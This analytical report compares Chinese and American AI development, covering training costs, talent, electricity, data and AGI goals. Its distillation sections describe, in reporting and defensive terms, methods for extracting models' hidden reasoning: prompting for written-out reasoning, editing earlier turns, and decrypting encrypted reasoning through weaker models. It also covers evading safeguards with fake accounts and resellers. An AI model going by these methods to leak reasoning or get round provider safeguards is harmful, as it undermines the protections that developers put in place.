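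Google researchers had published mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, but DeepSeek made a very large one work on restricted chips and then explained how. Moonshot used nearly the same design for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Chinese models may now help with this kind of engineering. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that largely determine how efficiently a chip runs a model.

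### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours and estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That estimate covers only the final training process, about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, but many commentators quoted it as the cost of building V3.

DeepSeek wrote in the same paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data and chip purchases. At around $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over the years.

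The figure is more useful when compared with the training cost of an American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He judged V3 close in performance to American models that were seven to ten months older. By his account, V3 was several times cheaper, roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, but his comparison is fairer than comparing one training run with an American company's whole budget.

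### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its own method. It started from V3's base model and set it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and each answer got a score relative to the others:

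score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Because each answer is scored against the others, DeepSeek didn't need to train a second large model to estimate how good each one should be.

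A version trained in this way alone, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a 2024 American mathematics contest. It learned to write longer solutions and check its own work without seeing worked examples during this training. The full R1, which also learned from selected examples, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. When *Nature* published the research in September 2025, DeepSeek said this extra training had cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

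R1-Zero is good evidence that a Chinese lab could develop a reasoning model without copying an American model's reasoning. But DeepSeek also showed how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. One of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47% on the same contest after DeepSeek trained it only by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

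### Why following costs less than leading

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 17,000 in a year and fewer than 3,000 in two. A delay of seven to ten months would make a model roughly three to four and a half times cheaper, which fits Amodei's account of V3.

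Followers benefit because methods spread through papers, open models and people who change jobs. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked on AI agents at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Followers also benefit from just knowing that a method works. After o1, every lab with few chips knew that reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a good use of some of them, and could skip many of the experiments that had failed elsewhere.

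In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. A lab short of chips can partly replace bigger training runs with better methods, and the American advantage in compute per model may be smaller than outsiders thought.

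But American labs can use the same methods with far more chips. If everyone improves at the same rate, Chinese labs will reach each level soon after American labs but never pass them. American labs also publish few of their best methods now, so new ones may take longer to reach China. Finding methods independently takes many experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese lab that wanted to lead would have to run many of the failed experiments that it can now leave to others.

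Ordinary progress can't explain all the savings in Epoch AI's figures. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in the three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1. R1 took about an eighth as much compute as Claude, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, it may have learned from American models' outputs, or Epoch AI may have overestimated the compute behind Claude.

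### What distillation can take from a model

The simplest form of distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's final answers. The teacher's reasoning traces, the working it writes before answering, are more valuable because they show the student how to reach those answers. Developers can also use a strong model to write practice tasks or grade a weaker model's attempts. Grading may be less limiting than imitation, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

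Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing this to a competitor without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese labs of getting access through fake accounts and resellers. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven labs, the original three plus Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave these counts of exchanges with Claude:

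| Lab | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
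| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

DeepSeek's February total was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train its small Qwen model. Alibaba's total was nearly 190 times DeepSeek's. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Some of these exchanges began with ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Someone testing Moonshot's model through its online service could have measured Claude by mistake, although Anthropic doesn't report that this happened. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published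 weights on their own machines.

The US government has made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of it too. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported.

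### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic linked accounts to labs through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust a company with a stake in the dispute.

OpenAI made a narrower accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning, mostly in two days in July. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for the core of the campaign but gave no success rate. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI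 also offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

There is independent evidence that the technique works. AI companies often send the customer a model's reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer's software can return it with the next request. Security researchers gave encrypted reasoning from strong models to weaker models made by the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. This worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies fixed the flaw.

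Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found universities and companies using American models to produce training data for Qwen and other Chinese systems (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. Much of the work Reuters found involves small, specialised models, so the review shows that distillation is common but not how much it contributes to the best models.

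Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the accusations in general terms, according to TechRadar. In July Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

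*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when the article was published.

Chinese labs very likely collected American models' outputs on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much those outputs improved the labs' own models.

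### New defences and ways around them

Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, new accounts on Anthropic's developer interface also can't use the common trick of changing earlier parts of a conversation to expose the reasoning that follows. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that such measures had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. The company says its false alarm rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

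That figure covers only Claude. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on its outputs to train V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* traces the claim to anonymous sources cited by The Information and finds no public technical evidence for it. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's researchers had earlier made a similar switch, moving to another American company's leading model when Fable's cybersecurity safeguards got in the way.

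Labs can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such records, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the customers' conversations.

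### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

The Institute for Progress gives the highest estimate. It credited distillation with the whole 6.5-month difference between the American lead it calculated and the one it measured. That difference depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain each year. At that rate, and with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a lab with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would be about ten months behind. A lab with a seventh would be about seven months behind, which would leave almost no difference to attribute to distillation.

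The timing also counts against distillation as the main cause. Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in its February accusations and about 190 million in those from March to July. If distillation drove the catch-up, the lag should have shrunk sharply as the campaigns grew, but Epoch AI's average for open-weight models to late May was no shorter than before. This evidence isn't decisive, because American progress also sped up, and distillation may have kept Chinese labs from falling further behind. The effects of the largest campaigns may also appear only in later models.

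scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, and considered distillation as one reason. Others were that following is easier and that labs can practise for well-known tests. Distillation may itself improve test scores more than real ability. Kratsios wrote that copied models don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That would fit the better results of Chinese models on public tests than on private ones.

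Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag by one to four months, less than good engineering and the relative ease of following others' work have. The models that Chinese labs release in 2027 will be a better test of its effect, if the new defences against it hold. But the results will be hard to interpret, because the rule on renting chips abroad took effect only weeks after those defences, and either could slow Chinese labs down.

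### Why Chinese labs give their models away

Most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company does so because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast. He thought a company's lasting strength was its team, and that publishing helped attract talented people.

Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to release open models. A foreign company that distrusts a Chinese online service can run an open model on its own servers. Its users then supply the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them. Alibaba can also earn money by selling customers the cloud computing to run Qwen.

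Open release also saves Chinese labs compute as a group. Moonshot didn't have to rediscover V3's design, and a university can start from Qwen instead of training a base model. American companies get the same benefit, so these methods don't give China a lasting lead.

Chinese open models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that they made up 17.1% of downloads over about a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy. A study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measured use more directly. It found that Chinese open models processed about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens in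 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices, so the share among all AI users was probably lower.

Price is still a large part of the appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper options such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the largest open models are no longer easy to run. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of 17 H100 chips. Most people therefore have to pay Moonshot or another company to run it for them.

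### The move towards closed releases

That creates a problem for the developers, because any cloud company can sell access to an open model without having paid to train it. Some developers have started to withhold model weights or delay their release. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. The most likely motive is revenue, since training costs keep rising and a developer earns most from a model while nobody else can offer it.

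Safety could become another reason for Chinese labs to close their models. China's state security minister warned in September that AI makes it easier to find and exploit software weaknesses, according to ABC News. Moonshot filtered material on this out of K3.1 Pro's training data but still published the weights. If more Chinese labs close their best models, they will earn more from each one but learn less from one another, which would hurt the labs with the fewest chips most.

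## Do talent, electricity and data favour China?

China generates more electricity than any other country, and nearly half of the authors sampled at a leading AI conference in 2022 came from China. Many people also expect its large population to give it more data. Qian argues that people who cite these strengths often mistake resources for capabilities. Electricity only helps build or run a model if there are chips to power, and researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

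Qian is answering Americans who oppose pacing (deliberately slowing AI development) because they fear China would use its other strengths to overtake the US. Qian therefore asks whether those strengths could change the ranking during a slowdown. A strength could matter a lot over ten years even if it matters little over one or two.

### Who educates the researchers and who employs them

Much of the evidence on talent comes from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which sampled authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give these results:

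| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Came from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

The American lead, measured by where researchers work, fell from 48 points to 14 in three years. But conference papers are now a poorer guide to who can build frontier models, because American labs publish few of their best methods.

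Many AI researchers educated in China work in the United States. In 2019, 56% of the sampled researchers with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. By 2022, graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Qian puts the share at 35.7% in 2025.

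Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to see whether these people had gone home. Exactly 100 of the 675 researchers came from China and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three to other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, and the difference could easily be chance in a sample of 100. This is good evidence against an exodus of established researchers. It doesn't measure how many younger people never left China, a group that Sheehan and Zhuang think is growing.

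Qian warns against treating a few famous returnees as evidence of a general brain drain, and the 87 support that. The ten who went to China hardly affect America's supply of researchers, but they had unusual influence. Two founded start-ups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

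A Stanford study cited in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* counted 31 scientists moving back to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The count covers every field and returns from any country, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers.

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the past year, according to Stanford figures that Rogelberg reports. This implies that arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the fall came in a single year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it. Stanford's ranking of countries by AI talent leaves out China, and if the migration figures come from the same data, they may not apply to Chinese researchers.

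### How home-grown is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that succeeded with people trained in China. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The original study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), put the share at 55.2%. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 authors with some American experience were the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations each.

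DeepSeek depends more on researchers trained abroad than its reputation suggests. Still, 145 researchers at one leading lab have never worked or studied abroad, so American visa rules don't affect them. This suggests that Chinese universities can now supply people for frontier work on their own.

The Hoover Institution also found that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a failure of American retention. But the study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, which would normally exclude a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google, so the figure doesn't show what share of researchers return to China. Sheehan and Zhuang used a better way to measure retention. They started with people in America and found that few left.

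### Small teams, young staff and scarce chips

DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. The headcount ratio probably exaggerates the difference in research staff, since Anthropic has a much larger business to run. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found only one sales job among DeepSeek's 47 openings in June 2026. *Topology of "China AI"* estimates that the core teams at DeepSeek and Qwen have 100 to 200 people each, and considers them similar in size to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that China's real advantage is its far larger workforce of network engineers, system administrators and data-centre builders. Those workers help a country build and run AI quickly, but they don't decide which research ideas a lab tries.

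Chinese labs also hire much younger people. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs ask for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Part of the difference comes from counting postings with no stated requirement as zero. Among postings that state one, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. Many of the "interns" at Chinese labs are doctoral students who stay for one or two years and have full access to data and computing power. Interconnected (2026) calls them the workhorses of the leading labs.

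Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of China's leading AI labs in spring 2026, thinks their use of students suits the work they do now. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes students who learn new methods quickly and will do dull work that improves the final model, with less fighting over whose idea gets used. He considers these teams very well suited to problems that others have already shown can be solved. Some of the technical leaders he met doubted that China would soon produce more research that opens up new fields, because that would require changing its education system and how it rewards scientists.

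The Chinese labs' most immediate problem was a shortage of chips, and everyone Lambert met wanted more from Nvidia. Even labs that follow others need many chips for trial and error. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Another hundred good researchers would therefore add less to a Chinese lab than to an American one, where they could test more of their ideas. The shortage, like the pay, also makes it harder to attract researchers back from California.

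### What electricity can offset

China generated 10,578 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 2.3 times the United States' 4,520 TWh, according to Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere*. It generated more than the United States, the European Union and India combined (Evans and Nam, 2026, *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*).

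China's electricity demand rose by over 5% in 2025, or roughly 500 TWh. That increase was larger than what all American data centres used that year. According to KPMG (2026), data centres worldwide used 788 TWh, 40% of it in the United States, or roughly 315 TWh.

China also has spare generating capacity. David Fishman, an energy analyst, told Fortune (2025) that the country's reserve margin, the capacity beyond what it needs, has never fallen below 80–100%. The margin may overstate how much power a data centre can rely on, because much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which depend on the weather.

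Qian objects that China has less electricity per person than the United States and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's supply (64%, according to Sixth Tone). Neither objection is strong, because data centres use only about 2% of the world's electricity, so a country with a surplus doesn't have to close factories to run them. Qian's third objection, that electricity can't replace missing chips, is much stronger.

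Electricity can compensate for chips that waste power. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares a system of 384 Huawei chips with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72. In the table, the systems' computing power comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* and their power draw from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025). The last row assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 30% less in China, the average difference in industrial bills that The Daily Star reports.

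| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s |
| Power draw | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power needed for 300 petaFLOP/s | 559 kW | 242 kW |
| Electricity for a year at that level | 4.9 million kWh | 2.1 million kWh |
| Yearly cost of that electricity | $274,000 | $169,000 |

Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computing power. Patel and colleagues put the figure at 2.6. China's cheaper power makes up for only part of this, so the electricity bill is still about 60% higher. But the extra cost is only about $105,000 a year, which a Chinese lab can easily afford. If each Huawei chip cost $20,000, the system's 384 chips would cost $7.7 million, and a year of extra electricity would add less than 2% to that.

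The number of chips a country can run is the smaller of two quantities:

chips running = min(chips available, power available ÷ power per chip)

China's computing power is limited by its supply of chips, so more electricity would not increase it. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, each of which does roughly one petaFLOP/s. At the efficiency of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, running that entire output would draw about 1.6 gigawatts (GW), or 14 TWh a year, not counting cooling. China's annual electricity use grows by that much about every ten days.

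Running enough of the same Huawei hardware to match Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 43 GW, or 375 TWh a year. China adds that much electricity generation in around nine months, but Huawei would need 26 years to make the chips at this year's rate.

The United States is closer to being limited by electricity. Generation projects waiting for a grid connection add up to nearly twice the country's installed capacity, The Daily Star reports, though developers will probably drop many of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company was short of power rather than chips. Local opposition could make the delays worse. In the November 2026 elections, candidates who campaigned against data centres won Senate or governor's races in states including Texas and Ohio, according to The Freedom Frequency.

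Despite these problems, the United States has so far kept its lead in computing power, and that lead was still growing in the first half of 2026. American companies evidently still find enough electricity, even if they pay more or wait longer for it.

### Why a large population supplies little useful data

In 2018, Ding put China ahead on only one driver of AI, which was data. The government calls data a national strategic resource and has set up a National Data Bureau to manage it. But organisations still keep their data in silos and local governments protect their own interests, according to *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) by NSDPI, an institute at the University of Virginia.

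Surveillance footage might help a system recognise faces, but it does little to improve a language model's mathematics or programming. American and Chinese labs pre-train on largely the same internet material, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, according to Qian. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat and Rednote, which block outside crawlers. Tencent could in principle train on WeChat, but it has little reason to share the data with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

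Chinese rules also add some work. According to Lawfare, developers must document where their training data came from and pass tests covering 31 safety risks before they release a model.

Training data from the internet also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

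Much of the data for post-training has to be specially made. Developers buy "environments", simulated workplaces in which an AI agent practises tasks and a program or another model checks the result. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a test suite for which the American company Mercor assembled 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals with nearly 13 years of experience on average. They spent five to ten days each building simulated firms with files and software. A realistic copy of an office messaging program costs around $300,000. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of this market.

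Lambert found that the Chinese data industry was much less developed and that labs often preferred to build environments themselves, which takes up their researchers' time. Labs also buy from American suppliers, and Dagher cites reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year on this. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure comes from an August 2026 Forbes report. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives, so it is a rough, third-hand guess. The trade itself is better documented. For example, the American supplier AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

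Chinese labs can get some of this data cheaply by waiting. According to people quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an American lab might pay about $10 million for a premium dataset and have exclusive access to it for one or two months. Chinese labs then allegedly buy part of it for $1–2 million. If the account is right, American customers cover most of the cost of the data.

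Data therefore favours the United States at present, though less than it would if American suppliers sold only at home. Dagher wants Washington to ban direct sales to major Chinese developers. A ban would slow those developers, but it would also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own data industry, and China has plenty of graduates who could write and check tasks.

### The case for China over five to ten years

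Dan Wang, a researcher at the Hoover Institution who writes about Chinese industry, used to think that China was better placed to win in the long run. In The Freedom Frequency he says that China has one giant constraint, computing power, and that if it ever solved this it would have almost every other advantage, including more electricity and more researchers. He says it already coordinates the use of AI across its economy better.

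Electricity forecasts favour China. It added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States, according to a BloombergNEF projection in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Wang writes that China has 39 nuclear plants under construction and the United States has none. If Chinese factories could make tens of millions of good AI chips a year, China could probably power them sooner than the United States could.

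Time also helps China with talent, even without a breakthrough or a new government programme. The gap in experience between Chinese and American labs will shrink as today's student interns get older, provided they stay in the field. If more of the best students remain in China, American labs will slowly lose one of their main sources of researchers.

Wang has moved away from his earlier view over the past year, mainly because the gap in computing power keeps widening. He thinks Chinese chips will take at least a decade to compete with the leading American ones. Beijing makes the shortage worse by restricting purchases from Nvidia to help domestic suppliers. Founders also remember the crackdown on technology entrepreneurs such as Alibaba's Jack Ma, which began in 2020, and the weak economy makes it harder for their companies to grow.

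If Wang is right about chips, China's surplus of electricity will become a major advantage only in the second half of the 2030s. Its researchers could matter sooner, because good ideas can reduce the computing power needed, and DeepSeek's young staff have already found several that do.

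## Are China's leaders and companies trying to build AGI?

Several of China's leading AI companies openly say they want to build AGI. The government has not made it a national target, and its main AI policies focus on getting people and companies to use AI. Analysts disagree about whether the government also wants AGI, partly because the usual Chinese term for AGI has a second, much more modest meaning.

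### What the companies have said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given the fullest account of his aims. At a private four-hour meeting in May 2026, he told investors, "As long as the team stays stable, I will certainly achieve AGI." A transcript leaked in July, and the Chinese publication 别处发生 (2026) collected 52 of his remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*.

Liang compared the route to climbing stairs, with reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026. Next comes continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as people do. He thinks a model with this ability could develop its own successors, which he calls a "gradual singularity". The last step is robots. He wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful to the company's own developers first, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI.

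Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). This is a version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI in November 2026 but warned of new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026).

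Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that improves itself and surpasses people in every area. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, said Moonshot gives its goals as AGI and globalisation.

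A Chinese company's use of the term "AGI" is weak evidence that it is trying to build it. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles", and notes that AGI there is just a business buzzword. In January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). A company at such an event has commercial reasons to say that it is working on AGI, whether or not it is spending money on it.

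### Do their spending and hiring match?

DeepSeek mostly acts like a company trying to build AGI. Liang told investors that products were a by-product on the way to AGI. He has ruled out video generation, 3D and "world models", which simulate physical surroundings, although some of these could sell well. He puts coding agents first and gives agents for finance and medicine a lower priority. DeepSeek even considered closing its consumer products in 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Assigned work is supposed to fill at most half of employees' time, leaving the rest for their own ideas, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The company also advertises hardly any sales jobs.

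The evidence here is a leak, and founders who are raising money have a reason to sound visionary. 别处发生 warns that its wording may differ slightly from the original, but the main points also appear in Feng (2026), *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, in the South China Morning Post, and in a Reuters story in The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which is based on a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai. Turning down products that could make money is also better evidence than a slogan, because it means giving up potential revenue.

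DeepSeek is short of chips. 凤凰网 reports that Liang put the company's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If these are roughly as good as H100s, DeepSeek had about a sixtieth of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has since raised roughly $16 billion in one funding round. Half of that would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, ten times as many chips as DeepSeek has, but US rules bar the sale.

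Liang believes that larger models work better and says DeepSeek trains at its present scale only because it lacks the chips for more (机构调研记, 2026, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光*). He hopes to narrow the gap with the United States to six or even three months using a fraction of the computing power. He thinks Chinese models may be able to replace foreign ones this year, but says this would not be AGI.

Alibaba has much more money, but its spending is harder to interpret. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That fits Wu's ambitions, but a cloud company would need many of the same data centres to serve ordinary customers even if it weren't pursuing AGI.

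Revenue limits what the start-ups can do. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Z.ai's heavy use of computing power for experiments suggests serious research, but neither Z.ai nor Moonshot can pay for a very large training effort out of sales.

Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most people realise. He also told Thompson that these companies see themselves as "fast followers" and expect to reuse American work on safety and security. The two claims are compatible, since a company can really want AGI and still plan to reach it second. Liang's emphasis on self-improvement is the clearest sign of a plan that could let DeepSeek do more than follow, because a model that speeds up the company's research would make it less dependent on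 American labs' discoveries.

### A Chinese term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore refer to AGI or to an existing chatbot that is useful for many tasks.

Chinese authors use *tongyong rengong zhineng* for both existing technology and "strong AI". Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on AI and international security, refer to recent breakthroughs in *tongyong rengong zhineng* and give large language models as the main example. Tsinghua University and Alibaba, in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, use the phrase to explain "strong AI", as opposed to today's narrower "weak AI". One CSET translation refers readers to a longer discussion of the term in a 2022 paper, whose title puts the word "general" in quotation marks.

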